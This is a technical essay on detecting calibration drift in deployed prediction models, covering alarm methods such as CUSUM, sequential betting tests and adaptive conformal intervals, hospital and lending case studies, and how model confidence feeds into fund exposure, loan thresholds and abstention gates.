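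All the evidence on stocks comes from one author's historical simulations on at most 100 stocks. Sanderink compiled the list of AI companies with hindsight, so it probably favours firms that later did well. The ranker also failed its acceptance test for the period from 2024, with a median 20-day correlation of 0.017 against a required 0.04. That period contains only about 14 independent 20-day blocks. These problems seriously limit what the study can show about monitoring in other markets, but they don't affect the bound, which is proved mathematically.

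### When the inputs change too

Pure concept shifts may be rare, in which case the impossibility result matters little in practice. A recession that makes borrowers default more often will usually change their incomes and debts as well, and the lender's example shows that even a small change in the inputs is easy to detect in a large sample.

The objection is right about degraded images, where confidence is a good alarm. The evidence for stocks is mixed. Sanderink's measure of drift in the inputs predicted periods of poor accuracy ten trading days ahead with an AUROC of 0.637, so the inputs did contain some warning. But only 16 of the 39 breakdowns in the 20-day rankings followed a period of above-average drift. That is about as many as chance would produce, since drift is above average roughly half the time. A finer measure of drift might have found more warning in the inputs.

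A short run on current data in spring 2026 was also inconclusive. On 13 March, a measure of drift in one input was 1.93, far above the review threshold of 0.20. In the week of 6 April, after a US tariff announcement, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was −0.60. However, the ranker had already performed badly in the first quarter, so this single episode does not establish that the drift came before the failure.

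Even if the inputs do change, an alarm may lack enough independent data to detect it. For N scores with a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ between them, Sanderink gives the variance of their average as

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

Increasing the number of stocks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the average score by 90% if ρ, the correlation between scores, is zero, but by only 4% if ρ is 0.1. Stocks respond to the same news, so their scores rise and fall together, and adding more stocks barely helps. Averaging worked so well for the degraded images partly because the images in each set had little in common except the type of degradation.

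A change in the inputs is also not always harmful. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes a model that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict which of them will leave. Without outcomes, a monitor that tracks only these inputs cannot distinguish two kinds of drift, though one may require a new model and the other may not. Confidence can also rise when it should fall, as it did on the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O.

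A fall in average confidence is therefore a good reason to look for outcomes sooner, but steady confidence is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The lender whose average confidence fell by less than one point could not have used another million application forms to find out whether its default rate was 7.25% or 29%. A hundred completed loans would normally be enough to tell, because about seven would default in the first case and 29 in the second.

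## Monitoring calibration in a deployed system

The surest way to check whether a model's probabilities are still right is to compare them with outcomes. In a deployed system, outcomes arrive late and in uneven numbers, and someone has to decide in advance how large an error calls for action.

### The procedure

1. Log every prediction when the model makes it, with its confidence, the inputs, the date and the model's version.
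2. Attach each outcome to its prediction as the outcome arrives.
3. At regular intervals, compute the log loss or Brier score, the calibration intercept and slope, and the accuracy of the most confident predictions.
4. Repeat the calculations for important subgroups, such as new customers or the patients of each hospital.
5. Compare the results with alarm limits set in advance.
6. When an alarm sounds, check the data for faults, then decide whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or suspend it.

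Version numbers matter because pooling forecasts from different model versions can hide errors. If one version's probabilities are too high and its successor's are too low, the two together may look calibrated.

The second step is easy to get wrong because outcomes do not arrive in random order. A borrower can default in the third month of a three-year loan but usually takes years to repay it, so the first outcomes from any new batch of loans are mostly defaults. A team that scored each loan as soon as its outcome arrived would overestimate the default rate in every batch. It should define the outcome over a fixed period, such as default within 12 months, and score the whole batch when that period ends. Partial outcomes, like the five-day returns in the previous section, can give faster results but need their own baseline.

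### What to measure

A prediction made at 95% confidence has a log loss of 0.05 if it is right and 3.00 if it is wrong. The average is 0.20 when 5% of such predictions fail and 0.49 when 15% do. But log loss also rises when the cases become harder. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 70% confidence has an average log loss of 0.61. The team should therefore compare the actual log loss with the log loss implied by the model's probabilities. A lasting gap between them is a sign of miscalibration.

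The calibration intercept, a, and slope, b, describe the error in more detail. They come from fitting the equation

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

to recent outcomes, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If only the intercept has moved, every predicted risk is too high or every one is too low. If the slope has fallen below 1, the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose actual risk is 75%. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of 81%, and a predicted 5% to an actual 19%.

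Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor choice for small windows. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at about 80% confidence, and an analyst sorts them into ten bins of ten. By chance alone, accuracy in a typical bin will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, the gaps do not cancel, and ECE averages about 0.10. With 10,000 predictions, it would average about 0.01. A team that switched from yearly to weekly figures could see ECE rise about sevenfold with no change in the model or the world.

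*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* puts the same number of cases in every bin. This prevents extra noise from nearly empty bins but leaves the upward bias. In a small window, one signed gap is a better measure, such as accuracy minus confidence among all predictions above 95% confidence. Those predictions also deserve their own line on the dashboard because people are least likely to double-check them.

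### How long detection takes

Suppose a model makes five predictions a day at 95% confidence, and each outcome arrives 20 days later. After a regime change, 15% of these predictions fail instead of 5%. The team counts the errors in 100 completed predictions and sounds an alarm if there are 12 or more. If each prediction fails independently with probability p, then

P(alarm) = Σₖ C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 100.

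Consider a monitor that raises an alarm when a model makes at least 12 errors in 100 predictions. If errors are independent, the probability of an alarm is about 0.4% when the error rate p is 5% and 84% when p is 15%. A limit of 10 errors would detect the change from 5% to 15% 94% of the time but raise a false alarm 2.8% of the time.

The first outcome from the new regime arrives about 20 days after the change and the hundredth about 20 days later, so the first full window takes about 40 days. By then the model has made 200 predictions in the new regime, and about 30 of them are wrong instead of the expected 10.

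A rolling window can give an earlier warning. On day 30 it contains 50 old outcomes and 50 new ones, and the chance of at least 12 errors is already about 30%. But for the first 20 days, no alarm that waits for completed outcomes can detect the change.

### Cumulative-sum alarms

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses of errors instead of waiting for a window to fill. For the same model, a suitable score is

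Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.1)

where eₜ is 1 if prediction t was wrong and 0 if it was right. The 0.1 lies midway between the old and new failure rates. Each error adds 0.9 to the score and each right answer subtracts 0.1. Before the change the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero, while after the change it rises by 0.05 per prediction on average.

With an alarm at S = 5, false alarms occur about once every 21,000 outcomes, which is more than 11 years at five outcomes a day. Starting from zero, the score takes an average of about 87 outcomes to detect the change, so the alarm would sound about 37 days after the change, including the 20-day wait for outcomes. Checking separate windows of 100 outcomes produces about as many false alarms but takes an average of 120 outcomes to detect the change, even if the change coincides with the start of a window. The CUSUM's advantage is much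 larger for a severe break. If 40% of predictions started to fail, it would need only about 18 outcomes.

The score cannot fall below zero, so a long calm period does not delay the alarm as it would with a running average. These figures assume independent errors, but errors in financial forecasts often cluster, which would cause many more false alarms at the same limit. A team can set a better limit by running the alarm on past data resampled in whole weeks or months, which keeps the clusters intact.

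### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test set to a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team runs it once. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a daily test at this level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. If each day's data were independent, the chance of a false alarm would exceed 50% after 14 days.

Some sequential tests stay valid however often the team checks. They work like a series of bets that calibration has changed. Start with $1, and after each outcome multiply the stake by 3 if the prediction was wrong and by 0.895 if it was right. If 5% of predictions fail, the average multiplier is

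0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1.00

so the bet is fair. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that a series of fair bets will ever turn $1 into $20 to 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every outcome and sound an alarm at $20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If 15% of predictions fail from the first bet, the stake reaches $20 after just under 50 outcomes on average. But the stake shrinks by about 5% per outcome during a calm period. After a calm period of 1,000 outcomes, almost nothing is left, and reaching $20 takes about 770 outcomes in the new regime.

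Farran's solution is to divide the original dollar among bets that start at every possible time. A bet that starts with the 1,001st prediction gets about a millionth of a dollar, and it still reaches $20 about 240 outcomes after a change. That is much faster than 770 outcomes. It is much slower than the CUSUM's 87 because Farran's false-alarm guarantee holds however long the monitoring runs.

Farran's full method, PITMonitor, tests forecasts of quantities. For each outcome, it takes the probability that the model gave to that value or a lower one. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor learns their usual pattern and bets on any change in it. It therefore ignores miscalibration present from the start and may raise an alarm when calibration improves. It also detects changes more slowly after a long stable period, because its bets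 reflect the old pattern, so Farran suggests resetting them periodically.

In 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 predictions before a change and 2,500 after it, PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 predictions for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space and spread.

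ADWIN, an older method, compares the averages of earlier and later data in a window of adjustable length. It did better on every measure, with 0.9% false alarms and average delays of 27, 27 and 115. ADWIN has no guarantee over an unlimited period, but 2,500 calm predictions are too few to show whether that matters in practice. Page–Hinkley, a CUSUM-type alarm, gave false alarms in 99.6% of the streams. Farran ran it with the software's default settings, so this result is a good reason to tune a CUSUM to the data rather than avoid using one.

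Sequential tests can also handle some kinds of dependent data. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses one for a robot whose successive position estimates share most of their information, which violates the assumptions of fixed-sample tests. The sequential test requires only that each forecast be calibrated given everything known before it, but overlapping outcomes can break this condition. For example, two 20-day returns that start a day apart share 19 days, so a team would need to test only forecasts whose periods do not overlap, or adjust for the overlap.

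A statistically significant change may also be too small to justify a different decision. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes an alarm that sounds only when a shift makes the current decision worse than an alternative by more than a set tolerance. A lender with a 10% limit on default risk has little reason to act if a group's risk rises from 2% to 3%, but a rise from 9% to 11% should change its decision.

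### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital data provide some of the longest records of how calibration changes. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on admissions from 2003 to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well but began to overpredict risk. The overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The study recommends updating models when calibration drifts quickly, rather than only once or twice a year.

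Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four systems for 18 to 24 months each while doctors were using them. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during that time. The table shows how each system performed before deployment, in its first six months of use and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
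| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Imaging-based risk | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail before ranking does. The evidence is good for the first two systems, whose slopes had clearly fallen within six months while AUROC had hardly moved. It is weaker for the imaging system, whose AUROC had already dropped by 0.03.

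The later figures for the deterioration system also include an intercept of −0.36. If that intercept and the slope of 0.71 come from one fitted equation, a predicted risk of 90% meant an actual risk of about 77%, and a predicted 5% meant about 8%. The system had become overconfident at both ends of the scale.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused faster changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), citing this and related work, reports that a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43%, after which staff temporarily disabled the model. Hospitals can detect a sudden rise in alerts without outcome data, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the extra patients are really ill.

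AUROC was again a poor guide to performance. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that AUROC barely changed in some models of death after surgery, while the trade-off between correctly predicting deaths and avoiding false alarms became drastically worse. The study covered one hospital and relatively few first-wave patients.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a self-updating system in New York City that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated its models if miscalibration had passed a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the originals. But 28-day survival takes 28 days to observe, so even this system could not have corrected itself in the first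 weeks of a new wave.

### Recalibrate, retrain or suspend

The measures that triggered an alarm help to choose the remedy.

| Finding | Usual response |
|---|---|
| The intercept has moved and the slope is near 1 | Add a constant to the predicted log-odds |
| The slope has moved but the ranking holds | Rescale the predicted log-odds |
| The ranking is worse and there are enough new outcomes | Retrain the model |
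| The ranking is worse and there are too few new outcomes | Suspend the model and use a simpler rule or a person |

Recalibration needs the least data, since it estimates only one or two numbers. But with 100 new outcomes and an event rate of 10%, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.33, so the right correction to the odds could be anywhere from about half to twice the estimate. With 1,000 outcomes, the standard error is about 0.11.

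*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that full retraining on recent data alone carries a higher risk of overfitting because the new samples are often small. Mixing in old data reduces that risk but also trains the model on patterns from the old regime.

Changes in individual risk factors do not always require retraining. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras. Yet a model fitted to the earlier data still ranked later patients well, and its calibration slope stayed near 1, while only the intercept shifted. The changes in individual factors partly offset one another, so correcting the baseline risk fixed most of the miscalibration.

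*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) provides a way to tell the two kinds of change apart while a model is running. Xu predicts which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and any model's predictions may be too low overall. Xu's slope test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and uses only which loans were repaid. The intercept affects that number, but once the number is fixed, the intercept cancels out of the probability of any particular set of loans, so a refinancing wave alone cannot trigger the test. Xu uses a separate alarm to track the overall level.

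Xu tested two models on data from January 2016 to August 2025, one frozen after 2015 and the other retrained every January. The level alarm went off for both in January 2018, so yearly retraining had not kept the probabilities calibrated. The main slope alarm, which triggers when the slope falls below a set limit, did not go off for either model, so the first remedy for both would have been to adjust the intercept. A more sensitive rule, which triggers on any change in slope, detected a fall in slope for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019.

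Xu also found that about 70% (95% interval 48% to 100%) of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUROC would have occurred even if the slope had stayed constant. Most dips in a monthly AUROC chart would therefore be a poor reason to retrain.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues ran a full cycle of monitoring and repair on past data from 1.74 million VA operations. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then used ADWIN to monitor calibration over the next ten years. After each alarm, they used a statistical test to choose between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration, favouring the smallest change that would help.

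The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three needed a correction in 2014, the first year after training, and the pneumonia and readmission models each needed two in 2020. Updating stabilised calibration in the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both in the readmission model, although that model then identified a smaller share of the patients who returned to hospital.

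Good overall results also hid differences between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating improved accuracy for both without closing the gap. Updating also improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the calibration gap between them was wider than with the original model.

Women accounted for only 9% of the operations, so every overall measure mostly reflected the results for men. Problems in small subgroups also take longer to detect. A system that makes five predictions a day needs about 220 days to produce 100 predictions for a group that makes up 9% of cases. Teams may have to accept wider error margins for such groups or collect their outcomes faster.

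### Intervals that adjust themselves

A system can also recalibrate after every outcome. Conformal prediction builds a range around a forecast from the model's past errors. For a 90% range, it finds the margin that 90% of past errors stayed within and applies that margin to the next forecast. The range meets its 90% target if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A regime change violates this condition. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, found that standard conformal ranges often missed their 95% target even after small shifts in the inputs. Their method makes the ranges wide enough in advance for any shift up to a size that the user must choose.

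Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead change the width in response to misses. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the rate that sets the width at time t. After each outcome,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Ten straight misses lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.01, so the method now uses the margin that contained 99% of past errors. It then takes 90 straight successes to return to 0.1.

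If the new errors are larger than nearly all the old ones, even the 99% margin will be too narrow. After two more misses, αₜ falls below zero and the range becomes infinitely wide. This is safe, but the user learns only that something is wrong.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

whatever happens to the data. If α₁ starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.01, the limit is 91/T. After 10,000 predictions the miss rate must be within about 0.9 percentage points of its target, but after 100 the limit is 91 points, which rules out nothing, not even a miss every time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly calls this a weaker guarantee, because it concerns average coverage over the whole stream. A useless method could meet the same target by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten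 and an empty one the tenth time.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with γ set to 0.005. It kept coverage near 90% for all of them, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when a fixed version failed badly. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, or about two years, so a run of misses in the first two weeks of a crisis would barely show. The method also adjusts only when outcomes arrive, so a 20-day delay in outcomes delays every adjustment by 20 days.

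### Monitoring without outcomes

Teams can still watch the inputs while they wait, subject to the limit in the previous section that no such alarm can detect a pure concept shift. A common measure in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts an input into groups and compares each group's old share, pᵢ, with its new share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Many analysts investigate when the population stability index (PSI) passes 0.2, but the earlier lending examples show how this can mislead. A rise in the share of heavily indebted applicants from 10% to 30% gives a PSI of 0.27, even though the model with the right default rate for each group stayed perfectly calibrated. A rise from 10% to 15% gives a PSI of only 0.02, even though the default rate could have been as high as 29%.

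Missing or late data may be a better sign of miscalibration than a changing patient population. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, all four systems were worse calibrated in months when more inputs were missing. Late data had a similar association in three of them, while changes in patient demographics had no clear relation to calibration in any. The link is plausible because missing laboratory results can directly make a prediction worse. But each system had at most 24 months of data, and missing inputs sometimes increased at the same time as the miscalibration rather than before it. There is still a strong practical reason to monitor missing data, because doing so takes almost no effort and a team can often repair the fault.

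Sometimes outcomes are available for only part of a system. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) predicted the emissions of 57 turbines but had emissions measurements for only one. They combined confidence, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from the training data into a trust score. On the turbine with measurements, accepting only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence cut the average error by 65%. Confidence was also lower on unfamiliar data from the other turbines, as it should be. But without measurements from those 56 turbines, nobody can tell whether a given trust score corresponds to the same error there as on the first.

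Another approach is to make harmless changes to an input, such as a typo or a paraphrase, and see whether the model's answer changes. The Collapse Index scores a model by how often this happens. Its developer tested it on two public text classifiers, one that judged whether a text was positive or negative and one that sorted news by topic. Both were right on 454 of 500 examples, but harmless changes altered 43% of the sentiment classifier's answers and only 9% of the news classifier's.

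For the first classifier, the index separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for confidence. With only 46 errors, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.09, but the difference is probably real. For the news classifier, both signals worked well overall, but 76% of the errors were confident answers that stayed the same after every change. A companion score, meant to measure something separate, was 0.725 for the first classifier when the index was 0.275. These add up to exactly 1, so the companion score seems to add no information there.

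These tests do not support the proposal's claim that the index gives early warning of declining reliability, because they measured each model only once and did not follow either through a regime change. Like every alarm based only on inputs, the index also cannot detect a pure concept shift. It is a sensible test before release, and a sudden rise in the index after deployment would justify a closer look.

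When outcomes aren't routinely recorded, the best option is often to pay to collect some. A clinic can ask two specialists to review a random sample of scans each week, and an operator can fit temporary emissions sensors to a few more turbines. If the team audits 100 high-confidence predictions, it can use the same 12-error alarm without the 20-day wait. Audits can't speed up outcomes that haven't happened yet, such as whether a borrower will default next year.

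The sample must include both confident and doubtful predictions, and the team must weight the results if it samples some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose it audits 100 of 10,000 high-confidence predictions and finds 8 errors, then audits 100 of 500 low-confidence predictions and finds 30. The raw error rate is 19%, but each audited prediction represents 100 predictions in the first group and only 5 in the second. The correct estimate is (800 + 150) / 10,500, or about 9%.

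## Acting on model confidence: limits, position sizes and abstention

An audit or alarm can take weeks to reveal that a model has failed. Until then, the model's confidence often still determines how much money is at risk, so the loss depends heavily on limits the firm set before the failure.

### How confidence becomes exposure

Many investment funds size their positions by inverse volatility. They choose a target for the fund's daily volatility and set

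exposure = target volatility / forecast volatility

An exposure of 1.0 means that the fund's investments equal its own capital. Anything higher requires borrowing or derivatives.

Suppose a fund targets volatility of 1% a day. When forecast volatility is also 1%, its exposure is 1.0 times its capital, and a 3% market fall costs it 3% of that capital. In the earlier example, 60 quiet days lowered the forecast to 0.425%. Exposure is then 2.35 times capital, and the same market fall costs the fund 7.1%.

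Lenders often use a threshold instead. Suppose a lender automatically approves $10,000 loans to applicants whose predicted default risk is below 5%. It earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 9.1%. If the true odds of default are twice the model's odds, an applicant with a predicted risk of 5% has an actual risk of 9.5%, and the lender loses money on the applicants closest to its threshold. Retraining on data from a calm year can make this worse by lowering predicted risks so that more applicants qualify.

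When regulators set a bank's capital as a multiple of value-at-risk (VaR), the same capital supports twice the position if VaR halves. Like the fund's formula and the lender's threshold, this rule permits the most exposure when the model's risk estimate is lowest.

Reducing positions when estimated volatility rises, and increasing them when it falls, is sensible as long as the model is right. A fund that ignored volatility would take far more risk in a crisis than in calm markets. But an error in the risk estimate directly affects position size, so the fund is most exposed to a sudden change when its estimate is lowest.

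### Floors, caps and stress limits

A volatility floor stops the forecast used for position sizing from falling below a fixed level. With a floor of 0.8%, exposure in the example cannot exceed 1.25, and the 3% fall costs 3.75% of capital. The floor starts to limit exposure after ten quiet days. By the end of the calm period, the fund's exposure is 47% lower than it would have been without the floor.

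The table compares this with a cap on exposure and with sizing every position for a crisis in which volatility is 3% a day.

| Rule | Exposure after 60 quiet days | Loss in a 3% fall | Exposure given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.35 | 7.1% | None |
| Cap of 1.5 | 1.50 | 4.5% | 36% |
| Volatility floor of 0.8% | 1.25 | 3.75% | 47% |
| Sizing for 3% volatility | 0.33 | 1.0% | 86% |

The value of a floor depends on how often large falls occur. Suppose each unit of exposure earns 0.03% on a quiet day, or about 7.5% a year. The exposure that the floor prevents would then lose money on average if a 3% fall came more often than about once in 100 days. If such falls are rarer, the floor lowers the average return, but a fund may still want it because a large loss can force the fund to close.

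As with the chance of a regime change, the fund has to set the floor from older data, other markets or a judgement about how much it can afford to lose.

Calibrating to a past crisis avoids relying on recent calm, but the next crisis may affect different assets. Stress tests can include events with no precedent in the data. If a fund decides that it must not lose more than 12.5% of its capital in a 10% market fall, its exposure cannot exceed 1.25 times its capital, regardless of its model's output. This is the same limit as the volatility floor, but it comes from a scenario that managers can debate. People choose the scenarios, however, and may choose mild ones after a long calm.

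Floors on individual volatilities also don't protect against errors in correlation. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between two assets that each have a volatility of 1%. If they are uncorrelated, the portfolio's volatility is 0.71%, so a 1% target allows an exposure of 1.41 times the fund's capital. If the two assets then become perfectly correlated, volatility at that exposure rises from 1% to 1.41%, even though neither asset is more volatile than before. A cap on total exposure limits this damage because it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of correlation.

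Lenders can similarly cap the number of automatic approvals each week, or total lending to one industry. This limits the damage from a wrong model even if every application looks safe, but it also means turning away good borrowers when the model is right.

### Abstention and human review

Instead of limiting the size of each decision, a firm can choose not to act on some of the model's answers. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. A wrong decision costs $1,000 and a human review costs $50. If the model's confidence is c, acting on its answer has an expected cost of (1 − c) × $1,000, so the insurer should act without review only when

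c > 1 − 50/1,000 = 95%

This rule works only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, each costs the insurer $150 on average, three times the price of a review. These answers still skip review because the stated confidence has not changed.

Raising the threshold helps if the model is still more confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct, but it also sends more correct answers to reviewers. It cannot help much when the most confident answers are as likely to be wrong as the rest. The insurer then needs to suspend the model, and has to use outcomes as the evidence for doing so.

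Human review also has limited capacity. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a week, the model refers 4% of them (400), and staff can review 500. If unfamiliar claims push the referral rate to 20%, staff will have 2,000 to review. The insurer has to decide in advance what happens to the other 1,500. Delaying them angers customers, while paying them automatically means skipping human review when more claims need it.

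A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs may make the same mistake as the model. In the earlier example, a loan officer would have had to phone the borrower or his employer to learn about the job loss. Reviewers may also defer to a score of 99%, so a firm that wants an independent opinion should hide the score until they have decided.

### Why less certain stocks were the strongest signals

Abstention and position sizing can conflict with the purpose of a model. Sanderink tested this on the stock ranker that failed in 2024, using the predicted error in each stock's rank. Inverse-uncertainty sizing puts less money into stocks with larger predicted errors.

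The portfolio buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and bets against the ten lowest, but ranking errors are naturally largest at these extremes. A stock ranked at the 95th percentile can finish up to 95 percentile points lower, while one ranked at the 50th can move by only 50 in either direction. If the ranking had no predictive value, the average error would be about 45 points for the first stock and 25 for the second. A sizing rule that reduces positions with large expected errors therefore reduces the positions where the model's signals are strongest.

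Across 1,865 trading days, the median correlation between predicted uncertainty and signal strength was 0.616, and the correlation was positive on more than 90% of days, which is strong evidence that the conflict exists in this model. Sanderink also found it in a second ranker, where sizing positions by uncertainty reduced the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility, usually scaled to a year) from 0.622 to 0.430.

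Sanderink therefore proposed a cap that cuts a position by 30% if its uncertainty is above that day's 85th percentile and leaves the others unchanged. The conflict remains, since many uncertain stocks still have strong signals, but the cap limits how much the portfolio gives up.

### What the gate cost

Sanderink combined the cap with a gate that closes the whole portfolio when the ranker's recent accuracy is poor. The gate abstained on 47% of days. The completed rankings it monitored had worked on 80% of the days it allowed trading, compared with 66% of all days. But they had worked on 527 of the 1,047 days it blocked trading, so about half of its abstentions were unnecessary by this measure.

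The table shows the main policies' results from Sanderink's later paper. The holdout is the period from 2024, which was not used to set the rules.

| Policy | Sharpe ratio, all 90 months | Sharpe ratio, holdout | Worst drawdown, March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal weights | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| No gate, volatility sizing | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal weights | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
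| Gate, volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing and uncertainty cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

The full policy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.877 overall and 0.925 in the holdout, compared with 2.730 and 1.650 for the simplest portfolio. Its worst drawdown, or fall from a peak, was only slightly smaller, at 6.7% compared with 7.4%. With equal weights, the gate alone did not reduce the worst drawdown, so most of the small benefit seems to come from the uncertainty cap.

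Part of the fall in the Sharpe ratio is unavoidable, because a portfolio that earns nothing in many months has less regular returns. If a gate closed the equal-weight portfolio in a random 47% of months, its expected Sharpe ratio would fall from 2.73 to about 1.74. Sanderink's gate had a ratio of 1.928 with the same weights. The standard error of each ratio is about 0.4, so these results do not show that the gate's timing was better than chance.

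The holdout figures are even weaker because they use only five monthly returns. The ungated portfolio's ratio of 1.650 therefore has a standard error of about 1.6. The drawdowns come from three monthly returns.

The first paper also gives two conflicting sets of Sharpe ratios. Its abstract and main table put the full policy at 1.877 overall and 0.925 in the holdout, while its introduction puts it at 0.884 and 0.316. Both sets are for the same policy at the same 20-day horizon, so different set-ups do not appear to explain the gap. The two sets also lead to different conclusions about which policies work. A version that sizes positions by uncertainty, after removing uncertainty's link with signal strength, scores 0.953 in the holdout in the table but −0.450 in the text. The later paper repeats the higher set but gives the length of its holdout as five months, whereas the first paper's table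 gives 14.

Sanderink defends the gate as a check on whether the model is valid, not a way to raise returns. The ungated portfolio made money in 2024 even though its rankings had stopped working, and a fund cannot count on that happening again. This is a reasonable argument for some limit, but a fund that gave up this much return to abstain would want better evidence that abstaining prevents large losses.

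The paper also compared the gate's decisions with the ranker's accuracy in eight periods and counted seven as correct. This scoring was sometimes generous. In 2018, for example, the gate abstained on 62% of days although the rankings worked well, and the paper counted this as correct because the gate's average score was above the threshold. In 2021 the gate abstained on 73% of days while the rankings were failing, and the paper counted this as wrong because the average score was again above the threshold.

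Reducing exposure gradually had a different drawback. When Sanderink scaled the portfolio continuously with the gate's score, the worst crisis drawdown shrank by about 60%, but the portfolio was still small when returns recovered, and the holdout Sharpe ratio fell to −0.34.

### Capital based on past crises

Bank regulators have tried to make capital requirements depend less on whether recent markets were calm. In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR, which is calculated for the bank's current positions using data from a 12-month period of severe losses. Banks hold capital for both ordinary and stressed VaR.

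Suppose a portfolio has a VaR of 2.33% and a stressed VaR of 5%, and the regulator sets the capital charge at three times their sum. If a calm period lowers ordinary VaR to 0.99%, a charge based on it alone would fall by more than half. The combined charge falls only from 22.0% to 18.0%, a relative drop of about 18%. The stressed part keeps the charge from falling below 15%, but how well that minimum protects the bank depends on which crisis is used to calculate it.

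The committee's newer market-risk rules replace VaR in the main capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall rises when losses beyond the VaR threshold get larger. If losses follow a bell curve, a 99% VaR and a 97.5% expected shortfall are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations.

Banks often lack old data for newer products, so the rules let them measure the past crisis with a smaller set of risk factors:

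ES = ES(reduced, stressed) × max[1, ES(full, current) / ES(reduced, current)]

The first term uses the crisis data. The ratio scales this term up for risks that the smaller set leaves out, but can never scale it down. The search for the worst 12 months must go back at least to 2007, so the last crisis stays in the calculation even after a long calm period.

Countries have adopted these rules at different speeds. US banks still had capital multipliers based on VaR in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version to January 2027. Under the newer rules, banks still count VaR exceptions to check their models, so the weaknesses of that test remain.

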